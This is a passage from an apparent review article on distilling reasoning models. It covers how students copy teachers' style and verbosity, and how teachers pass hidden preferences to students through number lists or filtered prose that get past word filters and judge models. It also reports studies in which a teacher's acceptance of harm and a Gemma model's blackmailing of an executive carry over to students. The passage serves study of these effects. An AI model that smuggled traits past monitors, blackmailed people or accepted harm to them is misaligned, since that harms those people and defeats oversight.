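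Two of the students also outscored GPT-4o, the model that wrote the imitations. With the same prompt, GPT-4o solved 16.7% of the AIME problems, Ministral 33.3% and Qwen 46.7%. GPT-4o could not have passed on a skill it lacked, so the training must have drawn on something the students already had. Longer answers are probably part of the explanation. Students trained on either set of traces wrote much longer answers than before, and R1's traces led to slightly longer answers than GPT-4o's.

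The wrong-answer traces still raised all three students above their starting scores on all three tests. On MATH-500, they produced between two fifths and half of the improvement that the correct imitations did. But the two smaller students, Llama and Ministral, scored 16 and 14 points lower with them than with the correct imitations. On GPQA Diamond, the wrong-answer traces did about as well as plain answers.

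This does not show that style works without content. Lippmann and Yang point out that the body of an altered trace still contains correct reasoning up to the answer, so a student could learn sound mathematics from it and ignore the last line. The comparison also lacks students trained on GPT-4o's ordinary step-by-step solutions, without the pivots and the instruction to backtrack, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the style and how much from seeing any worked solution.

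The evidence about habits is firmer. Students from three families learned to write at length from the traces of two unrelated teachers, one of which wrote that way only because it was prompted to. A student can evidently pick up this way of writing from the text alone, even if its teacher is unrelated to it and lacks R1's training. However, the experiment measured accuracy and length, not how often each student wrote "Wait".

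### Preferences hidden in numbers

Some traits do depend on the family. The best-known examples come from subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from teacher to student through data that has no visible connection to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a standing instruction to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not purely numerical, then trained a second copy of the same model on the remaining numbers. The second copy began to name the owl as its favourite animal. They also found the effect in filtered mathematical reasoning traces.

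The transfer of a preference through numbers largely disappeared when the teacher and student were different models. Qwen did not acquire the preference from numbers written by GPT-4.1. According to a summary published by Anthropic, the transfer occurs only when teacher and student share a base model.

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason. In simplified form, suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose weights $\theta_0$ have undergone a small change $\varepsilon\Delta$, which gave it a love of owls. For any input $x$, let $J$ describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step of size $\eta$ moves the student's weights by $\eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and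 the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta\right) = \eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the change that made the teacher favor owls, even if $x$ is a list of numbers. If the student has different weights, $\Delta$ describes a change to a different model, and the result does not apply.

A teacher prompted to prefer owls has the same weights as the student, so the transfer of that preference needs another explanation. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processes text. Training on the number sequences the teacher generated gave the student a similar vector. Undoing the student's shift along that vector removed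 more than half of its new preference.

To see why the effect rarely crosses families, Blank and colleagues took vectors for ten traits from Qwen2.5-7B and from OLMo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They checked whether adding a model's own vector helped it predict text that the other model had written with the same trait. Each model's vectors reliably helped it predict its own text, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written. The test measured prediction and no student was trained across the two families, so it supports an explanation for failed transfer but isn't another example of it.

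In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) did train such students and found a weak effect. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B to love cats, had it write a million number sequences, and trained a Qwen student and a Llama-3.1-8B student on them. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. They ran each setting only once, but repeated runs on a fifth of the data showed the same gap.

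The settings can also hide the effect within a single model. With 25,800 sequences, a Qwen student named the cat 3% of the time when the researchers adjusted all its weights and 87% of the time when they trained only a low-rank adapter, a very small add-on to the weights. A failed transfer between families may therefore reflect the training method as well as the families.

In an October 2026 study, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo removed the shared features one at a time. They used versions of two small research models, Pythia and OLMo, that can differ in their initial random weights, their pretraining text or the order of that text. They trained thousands of students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had none. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than any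 control did, and the typical rise, in percentage points, in those students' probability of naming it.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and text | 37% | 2.5 |
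| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row shows more transfer than chance would produce, so shared weights are not necessary, but they make a large difference. The median rise in Pythia is more than 40 times as large when teacher and student are the same model as when they share neither initial weights nor data order, though a few students in the second group gained far more than its median, up to 61 points. Most of the detailed work used models with only 160 million weights, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's language ability. Ordinary distillation might therefore produce less transfer.

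Tang and colleagues also counted how often the biased teacher began a list with each number, then replaced the numbers in new lists with random draws at those frequencies. Between 40% and 92% of the same-model transfer remained in Pythia, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo. So part of the seemingly hidden signal is just how often each number comes first, although nobody reading the lists would connect those frequencies with an animal.

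The habit of often writing "wait" after a calculation is visible in the reasoning trace, so Llama can learn it from the text without sharing Qwen's internal structure. The weak cross-family results with numbers are therefore poor evidence that switching families would prevent the transfer of visible mannerisms. Those results are more relevant to dispositions that the traces never state.

### Ordinary text that carries more than it says

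Visible and hidden carriers are harder to tell apart when the data is prose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to feel warmly about a target, such as Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while answering everyday instructions briefly. They removed any answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns linked to the target. A second model, told the target and how the method worked, then scored each remaining answer three times and rejected it if any score indicated even slight favour towards the target.

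The preference still transferred to students from other model families. After training on 20,000 answers from Google's Gemma-3-12B, these students named the target when asked for their favourite president, religion and so on. Students trained on answers from an unprompted teacher never named it.

| Student | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
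| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

How closely a student model was related to the teacher did not predict how strongly the data affected it. The newer Gemma, from the same developer as the teacher, was the least affected by the Reagan data. Qwen was the most affected by that data, but the least affected when the target changed to Catholicism.

Each surviving answer looks harmless on its own. Asked for three things people forget when planning a party, the teacher with the pro-British instruction wrote "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." An American would probably have written "trash bags". Another answer responds to a pet's death with "Oh, love, how dreadful." Neither answer mentions Britain, and both passed the original filters, but someone who read hundreds of similar answers might guess that the writer was British.

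Feng and colleagues found similar leaks in the Catholicism data. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". They repeated the check with a different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which rejected about half of the sampled answers containing such words and only 2% of the others. They then generated a new set of answers, filtered it with Gemini and trained students on it. With the smallest adapter, these students named Catholicism about half as often as before. The comparison rests on a single run, but it suggests that faint associations in the wording transmit much of the preference.

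In a comment on *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a blog post about the same technique, one reader distinguished this sort of subtle generalisation from a signal that only one model can read. A monitor built on another model might never detect such a signal, but should have a better chance of detecting subtle generalisation. The reader guessed that a strong model, shown the data and asked what the data was promoting, would name the target more than 20% of the time.

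The first premise, that a habit shows in the words, therefore needs to be read more loosely. It is enough for the answers to favour words that other models associate with that habit, even if neither a person nor a filter that judges each answer separately could detect it. Models trained on similar human writing share many associations. For example, Gemma, Llama and Qwen all associate "bin liners" with Britain.

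Phantom transfer is still quite different from reasoning distillation. The teachers were explicitly told to favour something, and in the main experiments such teachers produced every training example.

### A disposition in correct reasoning

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) uses teachers that solve reasoning questions step by step, which is closer to ordinary practice. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of its objective and the other to avoid it. On ManagerBench, a test in which a model acts as a manager facing such choices, the first version avoided harm in 24.9% of cases and the second in 56.3%, compared with 50.6% for the original model.

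The teachers then answered science, mathematics and engineering questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, so each student trained on the same questions, all with correct answers. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B.

All three students moved towards their own teacher's disposition. The Qwen students avoided harm in 58.7% of cases after training on the cautious teacher's answers and in 31.0% after training on the other teacher's, compared with 51.5% and 28.1% for Granite. The gap was 27.7 points for Qwen, which comes from the teacher's developer, and 23.5 for Granite, which comes from another company, so changing the family removed little of it. The same starting models also behaved differently when only the teacher changed, a comparison that most studies of inherited reasoning habits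 lack.

A second set of teachers, made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, had weaker effects. The Ministral students ended up in the expected order but with smaller gaps, while the Granite students hardly differed from one another. Ministral may have been helped by having the same developer as the teachers, Mistral, but Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

To find what carried the disposition, the researchers gave both Qwen3-32B teachers the same text up to each point in an answer and recorded the next word each predicted as most likely. The predictions differed at about 2% of positions. The words at these positions are ordinary ones, such as "how", "rather" and "outcome", and most mark a difference in only some of the places they appear. "How" marks one in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none in the other teacher's.

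Tang and Yen then trained new students with those positions left out of the loss, so the students still received the words as input but weren't trained to predict them. Other students had the same number of randomly chosen positions left out. The table gives the gap in harm avoidance between students of the two teachers, in percentage points.

| Student | Nothing left out | Random positions left out | Disagreements left out |
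|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

This tests the second premise directly. Removing the reward for 2% of the tokens removed 64% of Granite's gap and 28% of Qwen's, relative to the random exclusions, and accuracy on new questions did not change significantly. The rest of the gap remained, so the disagreements carry only part of the habit. The result also suggests that habits are harder to find by reading, because much of a habit can be carried by words that look ordinary.

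Habits can also carry over without teacher-written text. In a further experiment, which used on-policy distillation, the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only scored the tokens. Students of the two teachers again differed, by 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Granite.

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) found that a tendency to blackmail passed from a teacher model to one student but not to others. The teacher, Google's Gemma-4-31B, blackmails an executive in nearly every run of one test scenario where it finds evidence of the executive's affair. Conmy trained students on its reasoning and answers to 20,000 general prompts. The blackmail rate of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super rose from about 5% of runs to 26%, but a Qwen3.5-9B student stayed at 0 to 1% and a small Llama at no more than 3%.

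The Llama student often produced gibberish in the test, so its result is weak evidence. The Qwen student engaged with the scenario and dismissed the emails about the affair as personal. The students differed in size and earlier training as well as family, so Conmy's comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

In experiments without reasoning traces, Conmy found that another Qwen3.5-9B student picked up Gemma's tendency to express distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, though more mildly than its teacher. The same student model can evidently take on one trait from a teacher in a different family and resist another. A Llama student trained on a Qwen model's answers denied about 35% of the documented facts on topics that China censors, compared with 1% before training.

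### How far teacher and student need to match

A shared origin could plausibly help in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text that the student wrote. A teacher related to the student may be better at continuing from the student's half-finished reasoning.

Whether the teacher and student share an origin seems to matter little for simple preferences. When Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation to pass on a favourite animal, students that were the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage over students that were different models, and the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But a favourite animal is much simpler to acquire than the ability to solve a competition problem, so a shared origin may still matter more for reasoning.

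When a student is fine-tuned on a teacher's traces, the fit between the two can affect how much the student learns, so the same correct trace might help only some students. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that small models can struggle to learn from the traces of stronger reasoners, even when every trace is correct. It proposes measuring the fit between a trace and a student by showing the student part of a correct solution and counting how often it can finish the problem from there.

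A student can copy the manner of a trace but use it badly. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a blog post on fine-tuning models on other models' responses, describes students that did this. Training on another model's chat responses often lowered their scores, and the researchers tentatively suggest that it forces the student into an unfamiliar reasoning style. A small amount of training to restore the original style, on data unrelated to the tests, recovered most of the lost performance, so the student had kept its abilities.

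If this explanation is right, a mismatch between families can make the student's reasoning worse even though it still picks up the teacher's mannerisms. A student with little in common with its teacher could learn to write "Wait, let me check" at appropriate points and still be worse at checking than it was before distillation.

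## Verbosity in distilled students

A distilled student usually writes far more than its starting model did, but the extra length counts as verbosity only if fewer tokens would have given comparable accuracy. For example, a student that writes 15,000 tokens per competition problem is verbose if another student solves just as many problems with 5,000 tokens each. If the first student solves most of the problems and the second solves few, the extra length may be worth having.

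In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared students trained on responses from three teachers: R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, and AM-Thinking-v1 from the Chinese company Beike. The teachers answered the same 1.89 million questions, and the team kept only responses that passed an automatic check. It then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B on each teacher's responses. Only R1 clearly belongs to a different family from the student. The table gives each student's accuracy and average response length in tokens. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

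| Test | AM-Thinking-v1 as teacher | Qwen3 as teacher | R1 as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 98.4%, 3,496 | 93.9%, 6,429 | 95.8%, 3,613 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.2%, 18,199 | 62.2%, 16,976 | 52.8%, 13,496 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9%, 23,427 | 59.6%, 13,577 | 57.0%, 30,731 |

A student can evidently be verbose on one kind of problem and not on another. The Qwen3 student is verbose on MATH-500, where it wrote nearly twice as much as the others and scored lowest. R1's student is verbose on LiveCodeBench, where it used more than twice as many tokens as the Qwen3 student and scored slightly lower. On AIME 2025, the student that wrote most also scored highest, so its length there isn't evidence of verbosity.

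### Matching the teacher's length

The average output of R1's students is close in length to R1's own. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same 100 Olympiad-level mathematics problems. R1 averaged 9,250 tokens. Its 1.5B, 7B and 32B Qwen students averaged 9,897, 8,831 and 9,598, while an ordinary Qwen2.5-32B averaged 700.

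GPT-5 then labelled each sentence by its function, agreeing with human annotators about 86% of the time. The students divided their tokens among these functions much as R1 did. Exploring ideas and checking accounted for 9.2% and 10.2% of R1's tokens and 10.9% and 10.7% of the 32B student's, but only 0.9% and 3.4% of Qwen2.5-32B's. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning (11.6% and 8.9%) and Alibaba's QwQ-32B (14.0% and 11.1%) had a similar mix, so it is not unique to R1.

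### Spending tokens on the harder problems

A student could match R1's average trace length but write its longest traces for the wrong problems. Comparing trace lengths with human response times is one way to check. Researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute found that reasoning models do the most processing on the problems that take people longest, according to MIT News. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the original figures: R1's trace lengths had an average correlation of 0.57 with human response times within a task, and 0.97 across tasks.

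Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, applied this measure to distillation. The first idiom in the title refers to someone who tries and fails to copy how people walk in the city of Handan, and forgets his own walk. The second refers to a student who surpasses the teacher.

The team tested R1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's six Qwen and Llama students, and six instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families, here called counterparts. The six tasks were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, working out relations such as who is taller than whom, and judging causes in everyday stories. Between 24 and 310 people had solved each set. For each model, Hu and colleagues calculated

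$$r = \mathrm{Corr}(\log C_i, \log T_i)$$

where $C_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote on problem $i$ and $T_i$ is the average human response time. A value of 1 would mean that length and human time rise together in perfect proportion on the logarithmic scale.

They also compared the models' patterns of effort more directly, by correlating the logarithms of the lengths between models. They first rescaled each logarithm by the average and spread for its task, which left only the relative difficulty of problems within a task.

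| | Length and human time | Similarity of pattern to humans | Similarity of pattern to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.64 | 0.52 | – |
| Counterparts | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Students | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The students' lengths followed human time less closely than either R1's or the counterparts' did. They were also slightly less similar to R1 than the counterparts were, although that difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.09$).

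Total length gave the opposite impression. To compare it with R1's, the team divided each of a student's token counts by R1's average for the task and took the mean:

$$\rho = \mathrm{mean}\left(\frac{C_i}{\bar{C}_{\text{R1, task}}}\right)$$

The students' values were close to 1, and the overall spread of their lengths was similar to R1's. They wrote about as much as R1 did, but they didn't write the most on the same problems.

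Finally, Hu and colleagues calculated the number of tokens each model used per correct answer, which they call the inverse efficiency index:

$$I = \frac{\bar{C}}{\text{accuracy}}$$

A model that averages 300 tokens and gets 75% of the problems right has an index of 400. The team fitted the line $I_{\text{student}} = N \times I_{\text{counterpart}}$ and found $N \approx 2.44$. They call this a linear inflation law and conclude that students lengthen their earlier output by a fixed factor, however hard the problem is.

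An invented example shows how fixed inflation differs from length that follows difficulty. Two students each write 2.44 times as many tokens as a counterpart across three problems. One multiplies the counterpart's length by 2.44 on every problem, while the other writes 24.4 tokens for each second people need to solve a problem.

| | Human time | Counterpart | Fixed inflation | Length follows difficulty |
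|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5 s | 200 | 488 | 122 |
| Problem B | 10 s | 100 | 244 | 244 |
| Problem C | 45 s | 300 | 732 | 1,098 |
| Total | 60 s | 600 | 1,464 | 1,464 |
| Correlation with human time | | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Both students write 1,464 tokens, but the first spends four times as many as the second on the easiest problem.

### Doubts about the fixed factor

The example also shows a problem with the inflation law. Multiplying every length by 2.44 leaves the correlation at 0.55, because $\log(2.44\,C_i) = \log 2.44 + \log C_i$, and adding a constant does not change a correlation. If the students had lengthened every answer by the same factor, their correlation with human time would have equalled the counterparts' 0.53. It was 0.34, so the inflation must have varied from problem to problem.

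The fitted line could not reveal this variation, because it uses averages over many problems. Forcing it through the origin also assumes that students' token use is proportional to their counterparts'. Suppose three counterparts need 200, 400 and 600 tokens per correct answer, and their students need 900, 1,100 and 1,300. Each student uses exactly 700 more tokens than its counterpart, yet the correlation is 1 and the best line through the origin has a slope of 2.5. Hu and colleagues' correlation of 0.92 and slope of 2.44 therefore do not show whether students use a fixed multiple of their counterparts' tokens or a fixed number more.

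Other tests suggest that the increase grows with difficulty. R1's 32B student wrote almost 14 times as much as Qwen2.5-32B on the Olympiad problems, compared with 2.44 times as much on arithmetic and short logic puzzles. The R1 student that Tian and colleagues trained wrote nearly four times as much on AIME 2025 as on the easier MATH-500. These results are compatible with those of Hu and colleagues, who found a weaker match between length and difficulty among problems of the same type.

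Another weakness of the comparison is that Hu and colleagues treat the counterparts as the students before distillation, when only one of the six, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, is on DeepSeek's list of starting models. The other five students started from versions without the counterparts' instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues chose instruction-tuned models to separate learning to reason from learning to follow instructions. But for those five students, the drop from 0.53 to 0.34 is a difference between two models built on the same pretrained weights, so it does not measure the effect of distillation.

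The team also counted tokens differently for the two groups. It counted only the reasoning between the markers for students, but the whole response, including the answer, for counterparts, whose prompts had "Let's think step by step" added. The students' full responses were therefore longer than the reported counts, so the factor of 2.44 probably understates the increase in total output. The effect on the correlations is harder to predict.

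Some of the added length may also have been useful. The students averaged 90.0% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for their counterparts. The gap was large on syllogisms (96.4% versus 83.9%) and small on arithmetic in digits (98.2% versus 97.8%). The extra tokens on arithmetic look like verbosity, since the counterparts were already almost always right, but those on syllogisms may have helped. The efficiency index gives little weight to such gains. A student that doubled its tokens to raise its accuracy from 84% to 96% would use 75% more tokens per correct answer and so score as less efficient, though a user who needs correct answers might gladly accept the extra length.

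Human response time is a disputed yardstick. Hu and Wang, who both worked on the distillation study, describe other researchers' objections, including that models write long traces even for "2 + 2". In their own tests of two gpt-oss models, the models used more tokens on the harder version of an arithmetic problem in 47 of 48 comparisons, which supports the yardstick.

Two other influences could distort the correlations:

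- **Question length.** People take longer over long questions partly because they have to read them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between question length and response time, and removes this influence before comparing people with models. Hu and colleagues' formula does not remove it, so a model could raise its score by restating each question.
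- **Wrong answers.** Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that reasoning models spend more tokens on a problem when they get it wrong than when they get it right, whereas people spend less time. The students made more mistakes than R1, which may explain part of the gap between them.

Hu and colleagues attribute the poor match to the training method. Reinforcement learning reinforces long traces that lead to correct answers, so R1 could learn when length helps. Fine-tuning weights all tokens equally, so the student never learns which ones mattered. This explanation is plausible, but the study has no comparison group of similar models trained with reinforcement learning, so it cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of other differences between R1 and its students.

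### How much of a trace is redundant

A more direct approach is to count the steps that a trace could do without. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, did so for 21 reasoning models on 896 questions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-5 divides each trace into steps, labels their functions and works out which earlier step each correction or check refers to. A program then draws the trace as a graph, with shortcuts around repetitions, checks and abandoned ideas. It looks for the shortest route from the question to a correct answer, and GPT-5 confirms that the steps on the route are enough to support the answer. If the trace has $n$ steps and the shortest effective path has $L$, the redundancy ratio is

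$$R = \frac{n - L}{n}$$

The pen problem's trace has five sentences. The shortest path needs three: four packs cost £8, the discount does not apply to exactly £8, and the price is £8. The other two, the mistaken £7.20 and the decision to check the condition, count as redundant, so $R = 2/5 = 0.4$. Yet without that check, the model would have given the wrong price. The ratio measures redundancy in hindsight, and some of the steps it counts as redundant were useful when the model wrote them. Li, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy in the middle of a trace may help keep the reasoning stable.

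The method is fairly consistent, with 94% agreement over three runs. Models given their own shortened paths, with the answers hidden, reached the same answers 95% of the time. The table shows R1, its students and two other models for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Redundancy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.8% | 4,313 | 0.780 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.0% | 3,597 | 0.710 |
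| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.7% | 3,256 | 0.754 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.8% | 2,141 | 0.699 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.8% | 5,091 | 0.753 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 79.6% | 3,403 | 0.725 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 8,817 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 86.8% | 5,823 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.4% | 1,080 | 0.336 |

R1 is verbose compared with gpt-oss-120b, which was about as accurate with a quarter of the tokens. Li, Shi and colleagues conclude that the students inherited R1's redundancy and that compression into smaller models may amplify it. The ratios do not support amplification, since every student has a lower ratio than R1. Inheritance is possible but unproven, because the team did not test any of the starting models and because Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking has almost the same ratio as R1's 32B student.

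The distilled models stood out for abandoning correct answers. In one question, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had to pick the humorous edit of the film title "rain man". It chose "ruin man", which was correct, then took extra steps going back and forth between the options and settled on "rain men", which was wrong. Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that such students copy the form of reflection without the ability to verify.

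### R1 and gpt-oss-120b as teachers

The strongest evidence that verbosity is inherited comes from training the same base model on different teachers' traces. In *Learning to Reason*, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) collected 242,000 mathematics problems that both the updated R1 and gpt-oss-120b had solved correctly. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss-120b's about 3,500. The team trained two 12-billion-parameter base models separately on each teacher's responses. These were Mistral-Nemo, which predates the first reasoning models and so had no reasoning traces in its pretraining, and Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, whose training had already included some R1 traces. Accuracy here is the share of problems a student solved in at least one of eight attempts.

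| Starting model | Test | Accuracy: R1 | Accuracy: gpt-oss | Tokens: R1 | Tokens: gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | GSM8K | 97.2% | 96.4% | 3,883 | 609 |
| | MATH-500 | 88.0% | 88.8% | 14,293 | 3,456 |
| | AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 30.0% | 29,328 | 12,951 |
| Nemotron-Nano | GSM8K | 97.7% | 97.0% | 2,010 | 375 |
| | MATH-500 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 5,931 | 1,350 |
| | AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 20,179 | 7,980 |

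On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the R1 students used five to six times as many tokens for almost the same accuracy. On MATH-500 they used about four times as many, close to the ratio between the teachers. These students are verbose by the strict definition, and since only the teacher's responses changed, they caused the difference. The verbosity also crosses model families, since neither student comes from DeepSeek or OpenAI. Similarly, when *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) pruned one set of training traces by 30%, the student's own traces shortened from 189 tokens to 134.

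The gap was smaller on AIME 2025, at 2.3 to 2.5 times. The limit of 32,768 tokens per response probably reduced the measured gap, since the Mistral student trained on R1 averaged 29,328 tokens and must often have approached or reached the limit.

Nemotron-Nano's result also shows that further training can change a student's habits. The model had been trained on R1's traces before the experiment, but its responses after training on gpt-oss-120b's traces were a fraction of the length of its responses after further training on R1's.

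*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two teachers on about 500,000 problems, again using only correct traces. Its accuracy figures are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Starting model | R1 as teacher | gpt-oss-120b as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
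| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

All four students did better with gpt-oss-120b, and the Llama student gained 21 points. Shmidman and colleagues had found little difference in accuracy, perhaps because they counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. Li, Xi and colleagues averaged over attempts on four of their five tests, so those scores reflect how reliably a student solves each problem.

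Longer traces are more likely to hit the token limit, so Li, Xi and colleagues raised it from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens for three of the students. The R1-trained Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 54.9%, but the R1 students still trailed those trained on gpt-oss-120b. The token limit therefore explains some but not all of their lower accuracy.

To find out what R1's longer traces contained, the team sampled 100 traces from each teacher on the same problems. R1's traces had about 260 steps each, and gpt-oss-120b's had about 113. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified each step as proposing an idea, deducing something from what came before, verifying a result, or backtracking from an error. Its labels matched those of human experts on 92.5% of a sample.

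| | R1 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that propose | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Steps that deduce | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| Chance that another proposal follows a proposal | 0.53 | 0.34 |

More than half the time, R1 moved from one idea to another before working out the consequences of the first. Its students picked up the habit. On AIME 2024 problems, Qwen3-8B was 12% more likely to go straight from one idea to another after training on R1's traces than after training on gpt-oss-120b's. In one solution, about where a parabola meets a rotated copy of itself, it made a string of guesses that began with "perhaps" and dropped each within a sentence.

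Li, Xi and colleagues then tested whether the students needed all these steps. They deleted 10% of the steps from every training trace at random and trained the students again. Accuracy fell noticeably for students of gpt-oss-120b. It barely changed for students of R1, even though R1's longer traces lost about 26 steps each, compared with 11 for gpt-oss-120b's. On some tests, R1's students improved, including Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. With Qwen3-8B, the contrast between teachers persisted when the team deleted 20% or 30% of the steps.

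Random deletion removes useful and useless steps alike, so the result does not show which of R1's steps are unnecessary. It does suggest that losing any one of them matters less than losing a step from a chain of deductions, where the next step may depend on the missing one. A student can lose one of several passing ideas and still follow the solution.

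## Overthinking in distilled students

Overthinking is a failure to stop once the question is settled. Suppose someone asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:10 and the journey takes 55 minutes. One model's trace might run:

> The train leaves at ten past two in the afternoon, which is 14:10 on the 24-hour clock. The journey lasts 55 minutes. From 14:10 to 15:00 is 50 minutes. That leaves 5 more minutes. The train therefore arrives at 15:05.

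Another model might write:

> 14:10 plus 55 minutes is 15:05. Wait, let me check. 14:10 plus 50 minutes is 15:00, and 5 more makes 15:05. But could the clocks change today? The question doesn't mention it. Let me add once more. It's still 15:05.

Both traces are 40 words long, and both are verbose, since the opening sentence of the second would have been enough. Only the second contains overthinking. It reaches the answer in six words, then uses the other 34 to confirm it and raise a doubt that the question doesn't suggest. Token counts can't distinguish verbosity from overthinking, so the 2.44-fold inflation that Hu and colleagues measured could include either.

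It is often hard to tell where useful checking ends. In the pen problem, the check corrected a wrong price. Unanswerable questions avoid much of this difficulty, because once a model has identified that information is missing, further calculation cannot supply it.

### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, built a large set of such questions. Let $\mathcal{F}(P,Q)$ be the set of answers to question $Q$ that follow from the premises $P$. Removing the premise $P_i$ creates a missing-premise question if

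$$|\mathcal{F}(P,Q)| = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad |\mathcal{F}(P \setminus \{P_i\},Q)| \neq 1$$

In other words, the question had exactly one answer before the removal and no longer does. The team made four sets:

- 50 formulas generated by a program, each with at least one undefined variable, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"
- 300 simple word problems that end with a question from a different problem, so that a story about cookies finishes by asking about pencils
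- 582 harder word problems from GSM8K, each with one number removed
- 58 competition problems from MATH-500, each with one necessary condition removed

The researchers checked the altered word problems by hand to exclude any that were still solvable. They measured length as the average number of tokens per response, including both the trace and the answer. To measure abstention, they used GPT-4o to check the last two paragraphs of each response for a statement that the question lacked information. The open models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. The table gives each model's average response length and the share of questions on which it abstained.

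| Questions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 285, 44.0% | 4,757, 6.0% | 12,911, 42.0% |
| Swapped questions | 128, 98.3% | 1,996, 84.3% | 921, 88.3% |
| GSM8K, number removed | 219, 44.0% | 3,246, 16.5% | 2,302, 24.6% |
| MATH-500, condition removed | 525, 15.4% | 7,268, 3.8% | 9,876, 5.8% |

The published results probably contain an error in the figures for two other models, QwQ-32B and s1.1-32B. On the original, solvable problems, both average 1,896 tokens on GSM8K and 5,037 on MATH-500. Two models are very unlikely to match to the token on both datasets, so at least one of them probably has the other's figures. No two of the three models in the table match in this way.

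On the formulas, R1 abstained three times in 50, its student 21 times, and the instruction-tuned Qwen, which was not trained on R1's traces, 22 times. A faithful copy of R1 would almost never have abstained. The student also wrote 2.7 times as much as R1, which wrote about 4,800 tokens, so copying R1's typical length cannot explain the length of the student's output.

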